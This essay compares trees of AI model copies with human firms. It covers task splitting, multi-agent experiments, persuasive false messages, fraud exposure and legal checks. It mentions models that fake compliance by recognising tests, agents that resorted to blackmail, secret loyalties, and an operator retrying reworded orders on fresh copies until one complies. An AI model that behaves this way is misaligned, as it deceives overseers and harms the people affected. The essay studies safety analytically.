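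Collman answered that nobody could write the full list in advance, which was why the tree should have capable people in it. He was "pretty confident" that a good team with access to its own tree would find the right precautions within a couple of weeks, and he doubted that anyone could honestly claim more. He was less sure about a system trained by amplification, which wouldn't have the resources for such elaborate structures.

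In the bridge example, ten thousand copies that recalculate the $3 million repair estimate will catch any slip in the arithmetic. They won't discover the damaged piers, because the estimate correctly prices the repairs in the budget. But someone who doesn't know about the piers could still give a broader instruction, such as "look for anything in the file that would change this estimate". A firm would hesitate to pay people to read a thick file for such a vague purpose, whereas a tree could assign a copy to every page.

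Wentworth's objection therefore remains strong mainly when the missing fact isn't in material the tree can search, or when seeing why the fact matters takes an idea that none of the copies has.

### One procedure for every copy

Shah's point about reusable procedures was that a good general instruction is worth a lot of effort if every copy can use it. Suppose a reporting procedure takes 1,000 hours to design and ten hours to learn. A firm with 10,000 employees needs 101,000 hours to introduce it, and must retrain people whenever it changes. A tree's developers need only the 1,000 hours of design and a little computing time for each copy to read the instructions. They can also use fresh copies to test two versions on the same old cases, which a firm can't do with employees who remember the cases.

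Wentworth accepted this difference, but thought that if the argument depended on it, proposals for trees should say much more about the procedures, and someone should test those procedures on people. Shah expected a group of copies of himself to do far better than he could alone, as long as they had time to get used to a procedure and adapt it. In a tree of short-lived copies, the developers would have to adapt the procedure between runs.

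Wentworth also thought a small team of copies of himself would do much better than he does, and that a team with more copies available would do fine, mainly because it wouldn't use many of them. But he distrusted such imagined scenarios. He suspected that most people believe a bureaucracy of their own copies would avoid the usual failures, and that most people who believe this are wrong.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how the AI company had to work out such procedures for a search tool in which a lead agent gives parts of a question to several subagents. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes its account of the early failures, in which agents created 50 subagents for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist and distracted each other with updates. The developers fixed these problems mainly by rewriting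 the agents' instructions. The lead agent now has to give each subagent an objective, a format for its answer, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task.

One agent tested a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrote its description. Later agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. An employee who writes a better manual also helps colleagues, but only those who read it.

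Flaws in a shared procedure spread just as widely. Human testers noticed that the early agents consistently chose websites designed to rank high in search results over better sources such as academic papers. The developers corrected this for all later agents by adding advice on judging sources. In a firm, some researchers would probably have had better habits, and the differences between their reports might have alerted a manager to the problem.

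### How much time extra members save

Copies can also work at the same time. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modeled managers as processors that can each handle a limited amount of information. He judged an organization by how many processors it uses and how long it takes to go from receiving information to acting on a decision.

The simplest case is adding up a list. Suppose a ministry needs the total repair cost of 1,024 bridges, and it takes a member one minute to add one figure to a running total. P members first divide the list equally and add up their shares. Half of them then give their totals to the other half, who add them to their own, and this continues until one total remains. If P is a power of two, the delay in minutes is

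1,024/P + log₂P

| Members | Delay in minutes | Minutes saved by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | |
| 2 | 513 | 511 |
| 16 | 68 | 63 |
| 64 | 22 | 15 |
| 256 | 12 | 3 |
| 512 | 11 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 11 | 0 |

Adding the last 512 members saves no time, because combining the totals takes several rounds that must happen one after another. Most tasks would benefit less from extra members than this one, since few divide as neatly as a sum.

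Delay also limits the size of firms. In *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, Van Zandt and Radner (1999) point out that a larger organization can share information and costs, but slow processing leaves its decisions based on less recent information. Using a related model in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, Van Zandt finds that the top office of a large enough hierarchy costs more to run than its work is worth. The best size is smaller when circumstances change quickly.

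Cheap copies make larger trees affordable, but answers still have to pass up the tree one level at a time. If each copy thinks for fifteen minutes and all the copies on a level work at once, a tree of depth 100 takes about 25 hours, which is fast enough for a decision about a bridge but too slow for one about share prices.

### Which tasks suit a team of agents

Experiments with AI agents give more direct evidence of how much extra members help. On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with the smaller Sonnet 4 as subagents, did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answer by dividing up the companies, but the single agent ran its searches one at a time and failed to find it.

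A team also typically uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about four times as many as an ordinary chat, and a team about fifteen times as many. On another test of web research, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from doing more work, though dividing the task lets it use so many tokens at once. Anthropic considered most programming a poor fit for teams because fewer parts of it can run in parallel.

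*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams under the same limit on total reasoning rounds. It tested 260 combinations of nine models, six sets of tasks and five arrangements, with teams of up to four agents. The centralized arrangement is the closest to an amplification tree because a coordinator hands out the work and combines the results. The changes below are relative to the single agent's success rate.

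| Task | Success of one agent | Change with a centralized team | Change with the best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −1% | +6% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −3% | −2% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −39% |

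In financial analysis, one agent could read news and regulatory reports, another could study company filings, and a third could look at operations. Making an item in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, moved the material and crafted the wall. In the team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third did the crafting. The two sets of tasks had nearly the same complexity score, so the difference probably comes from how much each step depends on the one before.

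Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, the effect was −0.3%. Extra agents tended to lower performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less left to gain. Teams whose members worked without contact used 58% more tokens than a single agent, centralized teams used 285% more, and teams with a coordinator whose agents also talked to each other used 515% more.

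Kim, Gu and colleagues also used the agents' transcripts to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. This estimate rose by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked without contact and 4.4 when a coordinator checked their results, which supports having a coordinator. However, the share of failed tasks rose much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3, and the estimate didn't help predict performance once other features of the teams were taken into account.

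Anthropic's study measures what a developer can gain by spending more, which is the relevant comparison if copies are cheap, while Kim, Gu and colleagues show when dividing a limited budget is worthwhile. Their results are consistent with Wentworth's view that how a task divides matters more than the number of members, and with Shah's view that a small team can do far better than an individual when the task suits it.

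*Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (Coleman, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that a team of agents usually costs three to ten times as much as one agent, and its warning that most developers don't need a team. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with the simplest arrangement that could work.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tests larger groups of agents that build web applications. Its title refers to a book by Fred Brooks, who argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. As the number of agents grew, the tokens used per agent fell until there were around eight agents, then rose. This fits the pattern that coordination eventually takes up more of each member's effort, but the result covers only token use, so a larger group might still build a better application.

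### A tree of 2¹⁰⁰ copies

Shah's argument about size concerns numbers far larger than any in these experiments. If every copy asks two subquestions, a tree of depth 100 has 2¹⁰⁰ copies on its lowest level, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is about 160 billion billion for every person alive. The largest employers have a few million staff. A tree of depth 20 already has over two million copies in total, so evidence from human organizations covers about 20 of the 100 levels.

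Running this tree is infeasible, since it would take about 40 billion years even at a trillion copies per second. Shah relied instead on distillation, which adds a level with each round of training. If a round needs 10,000 examples and each example takes a root and two copies, 100 rounds take only three million runs.

Shah expected the trained model to be a relatively bad imitation of the huge tree. Suppose a lock opens with one particular string of 100 zeros and ones, and the only way to find it is by trying. The full tree could give each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings to a different copy. A perfectly distilled model would have to name the right string in a few steps, which no real model could do without a lucky guess. Distillation can preserve much more of the tree's ability when the answers follow patterns that a network can learn.

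Wentworth objected that the problems of bureaucracies seem to get worse as bureaucracies grow. He argued that one could defend anything by speculating that things change completely at some enormous size and happen to turn out well. Shah agreed that size helps only if a larger group of copies does at least slightly better than a smaller one at every size. He expected this because of the copies' other advantages, such as shared goals and procedures. He used the huge number of copies mainly as a reason to distrust intuitions about what a tree can't do.

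Used this way, the argument also weakens optimistic intuitions. If a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ copies is unlike anything people have observed, the failures of large ministries and the successes of large companies are equally weak evidence about whether it would work.

### Persuasive messages in a large tree

Wentworth expected size to cause harm because a large tree selects for messages that spread well. It might produce many persuasive but false messages, like the urgent one he imagined from a copy deep in the tree. Most would go no further, but the ones that spread best are the most likely to reach the root, even if every copy means well.

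Suppose each copy asks b subquestions and the tree has depth d, so that there are bᵈ copies on the lowest level. A fraction p of them produce a message of this kind, and at each level the copy above passes it on with probability s. The expected number of messages that reach the root is

p × bᵈ × sᵈ = p(bs)ᵈ

A deeper tree delivers more messages if bs is above 1 and fewer if it is below 1, because messages are then lost faster than the tree grows. The table assumes two subquestions per copy and one such message for every million copies on the lowest level.

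| Chance of passing a message on | bs | Depth 10 | Depth 20 | Depth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.8 | 0.0000001 | 0.00000001 | Almost 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 0.000006 | 0.00004 | 83 |

The average message sent is a poor guide to the messages that arrive. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 false messages are weak and have a 30% chance of getting past each level, while the other is persuasive and has an 80% chance. After 20 levels, the persuasive messages outnumber the weak ones by about 330,000 to one.

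Limited attention changes the result at the top. A root that receives two answers can't read 83 separate messages. Suppose each answer has room for only one, and let q be the chance that a copy's answer contains such a message. One level up, the chance is

1 − (1 − sq)²

While q is small, this is close to 2sq, so the messages spread as before. The chance then levels off, at about 56% when s is 60%. In the tree of depth 100, the root therefore has a better than even chance of receiving a message, whereas with unlimited attention it would receive 83 on average. A copy that reads a hundred answers may ignore most of the surprising ones, but the ones it notices are likely to be the most striking.

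Checking can bring bs below 1. If copies would otherwise pass on 60% of the false messages, a checker at each level has to catch more than 17% of them when copies ask two subquestions, 83% when they ask ten and 98% when they ask a hundred. Several checkers can share this work if the same argument doesn't fool them all. The developers could also restrict the form of the answers, since a copy that may return only a dollar amount can't include an urgent plea.

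It would also have no room to mention damaged piers. A true warning has to pass through the same levels as a false one, and if each level passes on 90% of true warnings, only 12% get through 20 levels. A checker is useful only if it can tell true warnings from false ones, which is easier when the warning refers to evidence. In strong HCH, a copy could attach a reference to the page of the inspection report that describes the piers, so the root could read that page directly instead of relying on every copy in between.

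Some messages also spread more than others in human organizations, and Wentworth thought that this kind of selection already significantly cripples civilization. But firms have far fewer levels than a tree of depth 100, so a message that spreads slowly may never become common in a firm. A problem that appears only in much deeper trees could therefore be absent from firms' safety record.

A distilled tree adds its levels over many rounds of training, so developers can examine the model after each round and intervene if needed. Wentworth also said he would be much more optimistic about a tree that could run experiments. The town can send a diver to check whether a river has undermined a pier, a question that copies limited to reasoning can argue about indefinitely.

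## Legal duties, whistleblowers and other checks on firms

An engineer who inspects a bridge reports to her manager, but people outside the firm also affect what she writes. A licensing board can end her career, and a prosecutor can charge her personally if she certifies a bridge she knows is unsafe. A rival firm that wants the town's business will point out that the town doesn't need a new bridge, and a local reporter may ask who would profit from one. If her manager tells her to change her findings, she can refuse, resign or report him.

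An engineering firm's internal organization is therefore only part of the reason it gives a town honest advice. An amplification tree reproduces some of that organization by dividing a task and passing the answers up, but it doesn't reproduce outside checks such as licensing boards, rival firms and reporters. If firms behave well largely because of these outsiders, and because some employees won't go along with wrongdoing, then judging a tree without these checks by the record of firms would overestimate its safety.

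### How the law reaches inside a firm

Courts can fine a company after it does harm, but the law also governs how companies are formed and run. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in America. States grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve a corporation that keeps breaking the law, although they regard this as an extreme remedy. Directors violate their duty to the company if they deliberately make it break the law, and they also have to watch for violations by other people in it. Courts can bar people who break certain laws from serving as directors again.

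Ordinary employees likewise have no legal duty to obey an unlawful instruction, and they remain personally liable if they obey one.

These rules make it hard to say which part of a firm's good conduct comes from its structure and which from its surroundings. A large public company has an audit committee because the law requires one. A developer could imitate this structure by assigning one copy in a tree to be the audit committee, but that copy would have no personal liability, and nobody outside the tree would expect a report from it.

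It isn't clear whom a court would hold responsible for what AI agents do. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who hires AI agents in place of employees and leaves them to work without oversight. The agents aren't legal persons, and a court might struggle to hold the founder liable for something they did on their own. At most, the founder would risk punishment for a crime, whereas in an ordinary firm everyone who takes part in one does.

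### A fraud that the board approved

The collapse of the energy company Enron shows what can happen when the people at the top approve wrongdoing. In 1999 Enron's board exempted the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, from the company's code of conduct so that he could run partnerships that did business with Enron. The partnerships helped Enron hide losses from its investors, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, signed the accounts.

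In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president at Enron, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that its accounting might bring the company down. Lay asked Enron's usual law firm to look into it, and the firm saw no need for a wider investigation. Enron filed for bankruptcy that December.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) credits the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with starting the exposure of Enron, because it questioned the quality of the company's profits in September 2000. Watkins, whom the press made famous as the Enron whistleblower, wrote to Lay almost a year later.

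Fastow made millions from the partnerships, and a copy in a tree would have no such temptation. The way the warning failed is more relevant to trees. Watkins took her warning to the company's leaders, who chose the investigators and decided what to do with the findings. If the root of a tree has a bad aim or a mistaken belief, a warning from another copy would likewise go to the root, which would decide whether to ask for a review, and a copy of the same model would write that review.

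### Who exposes fraud

Enron is one of 216 cases in the study, which covers frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. The economists left out lawsuits that looked frivolous, then read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had exposed the fraud. Most of the companies settled without admitting anything, so these are alleged frauds.

The companies' own governance revealed about 30% of the cases, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis. Individual employees and outsiders exposed the other 152. The working-paper version, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), gives this breakdown:

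| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who bet on a fall in the share price | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms that sue on shareholders' behalf | 3% |

No group exposed more than 17% of the cases, though journalists' share rises to 24% when cases are weighted by the fines and settlements that followed. A developer who adds one kind of check to a tree, such as an auditor, therefore reproduces only a small part of the checks on a firm.

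Employees and auditors come closest to having counterparts in a tree, because they see the company's private records. Money seems to affect whether employees report fraud. Someone who reports a fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

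Employees and auditors also have good reasons to keep quiet. Among whistleblowing employees who gave their names, 82% said that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client half the time, usually because the client replaced them. When somebody else exposed the fraud, auditors lost the client only about 15% of the time.

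A copy has no job to lose, so fear of being fired wouldn't keep it quiet. This could make copies better whistleblowers than employees if they cared about wrongdoing and had someone to tell. But in the basic tree, a copy could warn only its superior, as Watkins did.

Changes outside a company can affect how much fraud comes to light, even if the company's structure stays the same. After the Enron scandal, a new auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, and the share of exposed frauds that auditors brought to light rose from 6% to 24%. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence, however, that a new law protecting whistleblowers had any effect.

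### Frauds that nobody finds

An organization's record shows only the wrongdoing that somebody exposed. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the fall of Arthur Andersen to estimate how much goes undetected. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large public companies, and all of them came under suspicion after the Enron scandal. New auditors examined their books, and journalists and short sellers looked for similar frauds.

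The study assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and earlier research supports this. Suppose investigators then exposed old frauds at three times as many of Andersen's former clients, in proportion, as at other companies. Ordinary scrutiny must have been missing at least two thirds of the frauds. The share of companies that commit fraud follows from

P(fraud) = P(fraud and caught)/P(caught if there is fraud)

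The estimated chance of getting caught ranges from 29% to 52%, depending on the definition of misconduct. Dyck and colleagues consider 33% the best estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. They conclude that about 10% of large public companies are committing securities fraud in an average year. The true figure may be higher, because even determined investigators will miss some frauds.

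Counting only the exposed frauds would suggest that about 3% of these companies were cheating. The claim that organizations are fairly safe depends on a record that also leaves out undetected harms. That record is probably more complete for harms with obvious victims, since a company can hide a false profit more easily than a collapsed bridge. But a tree would mostly give advice, and subtly bad advice may be more like a false profit than a collapsed bridge, so the absence of known disasters is weak evidence that an organization's advice is sound.

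The 10% is also the rate with all the outside checks in place. Nobody knows what it would be without them, because a study of exposed frauds can't count the ones that the checks prevented. If outside checks deter a share d of the frauds that companies would otherwise commit, then

rate without outside checks = 10%/(1 − d)

The last column below applies to an unchecked tree with half as strong a tendency toward comparable harm as a firm has.

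| Share of frauds that outside checks deter | Firms with outside checks | Firms without them | Tree without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 75% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| 90% | 10% | 100% | 50% |

If outside checks deter more than half of all frauds, the tree does more harm than today's firms, even though its members are half as inclined to commit fraud. Every row fits the same observed rate of 10%, so we can't use that rate to work out which row is right.

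Half may be too pessimistic, since people commit most corporate fraud for private gain, and copies with a shared goal wouldn't seek that. But the people who operate the tree still want money and power, and the copies would work for them.

### Orders that nobody refuses

Powerful people usually need help to do harm on a large scale, and some of the people they ask will refuse. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and economies serve human interests partly because they need humans to run them. Even a totalitarian state needs people for its police and army, and those people can disobey orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. If AI systems can do their work, a ruler no longer needs their consent.

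The report *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), applies this to coups. Someone who plans a coup today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. A very small group might be able to seize power without them if it had a sufficiently capable AI workforce that obeyed one leader.

O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchmen" for AI agents that are loyal to their users but have no aversion to breaking the law. A human accomplice may give evidence in exchange for a lighter sentence, but an AI henchman would have no selfish reason to do so. Its user could also erase its memory, leaving less evidence for investigators.

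Suppose a fraud needs the help of twenty employees, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that all twenty take part is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If the manager uses twenty copies of one model instead, and the model has a 10% chance of being one that refuses, the chance that they all take part is 90%.

An employee who refuses a request remembers it. Her manager can't reword it and ask again as if for the first time, and he has to worry about whom she will tell. A copy that refuses soon ends, and the operator can try another wording on a fresh copy. If each wording has an independent 1% chance of working, 300 attempts give a 95% chance that at least one works. The operator can then use that wording on every other copy.

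Human refusal is an unreliable protection, since governments that carried out mass murder found enough people to help. Many of Enron's employees and advisers must have seen parts of the scheme, and it still lasted for years. So replacing people with copies removes a check that sometimes fails. But its successes are probably underrepresented in the record, because a plan that nobody will carry out leaves few traces.

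### Training copies to refuse

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers build AI agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to do anything illegal. They want the law to require this in high-stakes settings, especially government.

Earlier proposals for law-abiding machines usually translated a few rules into code. Current models can read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language, so developers could train them to follow a broad range of existing law. The aim is to make unlawful conduct unlikely instead of relying on punishment afterward.

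Trained refusal could work better than human refusal because a copy could look up the law before acting and needs no courage to refuse. Soldiers may not know that an order is unlawful, and accountants may sign false reports because they fear losing their jobs. A developer who succeeds in training one model to refuse has also trained every copy of it, while a firm depends on enough of its employees standing up to their managers.

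It is hard to tell whether the training has succeeded. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that the law could place duties on AI agents but doubts that developers can reliably make the agents obey. A model may learn "performative compliance", behaving lawfully in tests but stopping when oversight weakens. The paper cites experiments in which models recognized a test and changed their behavior to pass it. It also cites Anthropic experiments in which agents resorted to blackmail, often despite explicit instructions against such behavior.

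A model might also obey the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. Developers could train it to follow the purpose, but the model would then need to judge what the law is for. Hernandez Delgado argues that this brings back the disputes about values that focusing on law was supposed to avoid. The paper recommends testing whether a model's obedience depends on the situation, along with monitoring and limits on what a model can do after its release.

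Even a sincere disposition to refuse is a single point of failure if every copy has the same one. If fifty employees each have an independent 10% chance of refusing, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one will. To match them, a model that takes over all fifty jobs would have to refuse 99.5% of the time, however the operator words the order. Developers may be able to train a model to that standard for familiar crimes, but it is much harder to show that they have done so for an order nobody thought to test. A copy also may not recognize a crime if it sees only a small part of the plan.

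The people who control the training could also remove the disposition or add an exception for themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about secret loyalties of this kind, which would pass to every copy of the model. A company's director can't quickly and secretly retrain the whole staff.

Developers could restore some independence by requiring a human signature before the tree's advice takes effect, preferably from someone the operator can't fire. But the signer would need to understand the advice, which becomes harder as the tree becomes more capable.

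A disposition to obey the law also does not prevent harm that is legal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful when AI systems take them at much greater speed or scale. For example, a resident has a right to ask the town for its bridge records. If a tree sent the town a million such requests, it might break no law, but it would overwhelm the office.

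### What the new state laws cover

Outside checks on AI are no longer hypothetical. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted for developers of the most advanced models. The laws mainly concern transparency, safety frameworks and the reporting of incidents. In December 2026 they stand as follows:

| Law | Status | Main duties of large developers |
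|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and respect protections for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Registration open, in effect from January 1, 2027 | Register with the state, publish a safety framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, in effect from the start of 2027 | Duties similar to those in the other two states, and annual independent audits from 2028 |

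New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Its law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that Illinois modeled its law on California's and New York's, as part of an effort by states to set a national standard while Congress fails to act. California's legislators weakened their bill after industry lobbying, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that they dropped provisions on liability.

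These duties apply to the company that develops a model and don't cover what happens inside a tree. In the bridge example, the copy that priced the repair never learned about the damaged piers. A developer could publish an excellent safety framework, register in New York and pass its audit in Illinois without anyone discovering this. A small consulting firm that built the tree from another company's model would fall far below New York's revenue threshold.

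The whistleblower rules protect people who work for the developer. These people may learn of a problem from the tree's records or from internal tests, so the rules partly restore a check that exposed 17% of the frauds in the study. The finding on the earlier whistleblower law suggests that protection alone may achieve little, and the high share of employee reports in health care suggests that rewards would do more.

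Incident reports depend on someone recognizing an incident. If a model helps a criminal attack a power station, the developer will probably hear about it. But if a tree advises a town to repair a bridge that needs replacing, the mistake may not show for ten years, and a 72-hour reporting deadline won't help anyone find it sooner.

Illinois's audits come closest to an outside look at how a developer works. Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, describes them as annual audits of safety practices by independent third parties. These auditors can find out whether a developer runs the tests it has promised. Financial audits give reason for modest expectations, since auditors exposed only a tenth of the frauds and often lost the client when they did. If AI developers can choose and replace their auditors, those auditors will face the same pressure.

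A tree's internal steps could be easier to inspect than a firm's, because every question and answer in the basic tree is a written message. If the operator saves the messages and the copies' states, an inspector could read the whole exchange about the bridge, then restart the copy that gave the repair price and ask what it had assumed. A regulator can't do that with a meeting held last year. However, sampling 1% of the messages in a large tree is better at finding recurring problems, and will usually miss a harmful step that occurs only once.

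Developers could also let any copy alert a person outside the tree. If one copy in a thousand raises a false alarm, a tree of two million copies produces about 2,000 false alarms per question. A person who spends five minutes on each would need about 167 hours to read them. Human whistleblowers raise fewer alarms, partly because reporting can ruin their careers. That risk deters true reports, and presumably weak ones too. Other copies could sort the alarms, but then the same model would again filter the warnings before they reached a person.

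### What outside rules cost

Outside checks also slow large organizations down, which Shah came to see as a difference in the tree's favor. A startup may get away with things that would draw a regulator's attention at a large bank. If rules like these are a major reason why large organizations disappoint, an unregulated tree could do better than their record suggests.

Kulveit and colleagues made a similar comparison in early 2025. Employing people means dealing with minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI systems then faced few equivalent rules or costs. The three state laws have since added some for the largest developers.

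After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on corporate accounts. Dyck and colleagues cite an estimate that companies spent $19.9 billion a year to comply. They put the annual cost of corporate fraud in 2004 at $254 billion, or 1.6% of the value of public companies. The act therefore cost companies about 0.13% of their value each year, and would pay for itself if it lowered the share of companies committing fraud from 10% to about 9%. A cost that small can't explain much of why large corporations move more slowly than startups.

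Other rules cause delays, and their effects are harder to measure. An engineering firm may wait years for permission to build a town's bridge. That rule applies to the bridge, so the town would need the same permission if a tree had designed it. A tree escapes mainly the rules on how members work, such as limits on hours and license requirements. It therefore gains less from the absence of regulation than a comparison between startups and large companies suggests.

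Rules can even make an organization more useful. Investors lend money to strangers because an auditor has looked at the accounts, and a town acts on an engineer's report because she could lose her license for lying. People might not trust an unregulated tree's report enough to act on it, even if the report were better.

A developer also cannot combine the most hopeful estimate of the tree's capability with the most hopeful estimate of its safety, because the capability estimate assumes that the tree is free of the rules that hold firms back, while the safety estimate relies on the conduct of firms that had to obey those rules.

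Developers who want a safe tree will probably impose rules of their own. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one participant suggested that these might slow a tree much as outside rules slow a bureaucracy. For example, a developer might require every copy to make its reasoning transparent, so that overseers can judge how it reached its answer as well as the answer itself. Someone replied that overseers might give bad feedback on the reasoning, or that the burden of being transparent might itself cause the usual problems of bureaucracy. The respondent was unsure about the second possibility but mostly dismissed the first, because outsiders pay little attention to the effects of the rules they force on bureaucracies, whereas developers would presumably watch the effects of their feedback closely.

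Part of that burden is easy to estimate. Suppose a copy can state its answer in 200 tokens but needs 1,000 to explain it. A copy with two subquestions then has to read 2,000 tokens instead of 400. That is five times as much reading, but copies are cheap enough to run that a developer may not mind.

The rule that copies must show their reasoning does more harm when a copy has good judgment that it can't put into words. A translator who had to justify every choice to an overseer might pick the phrase with the best justification over the one that sounds right. A tree that has to show its reasoning could lose some of its ability in the same way, and faster computers wouldn't restore it.
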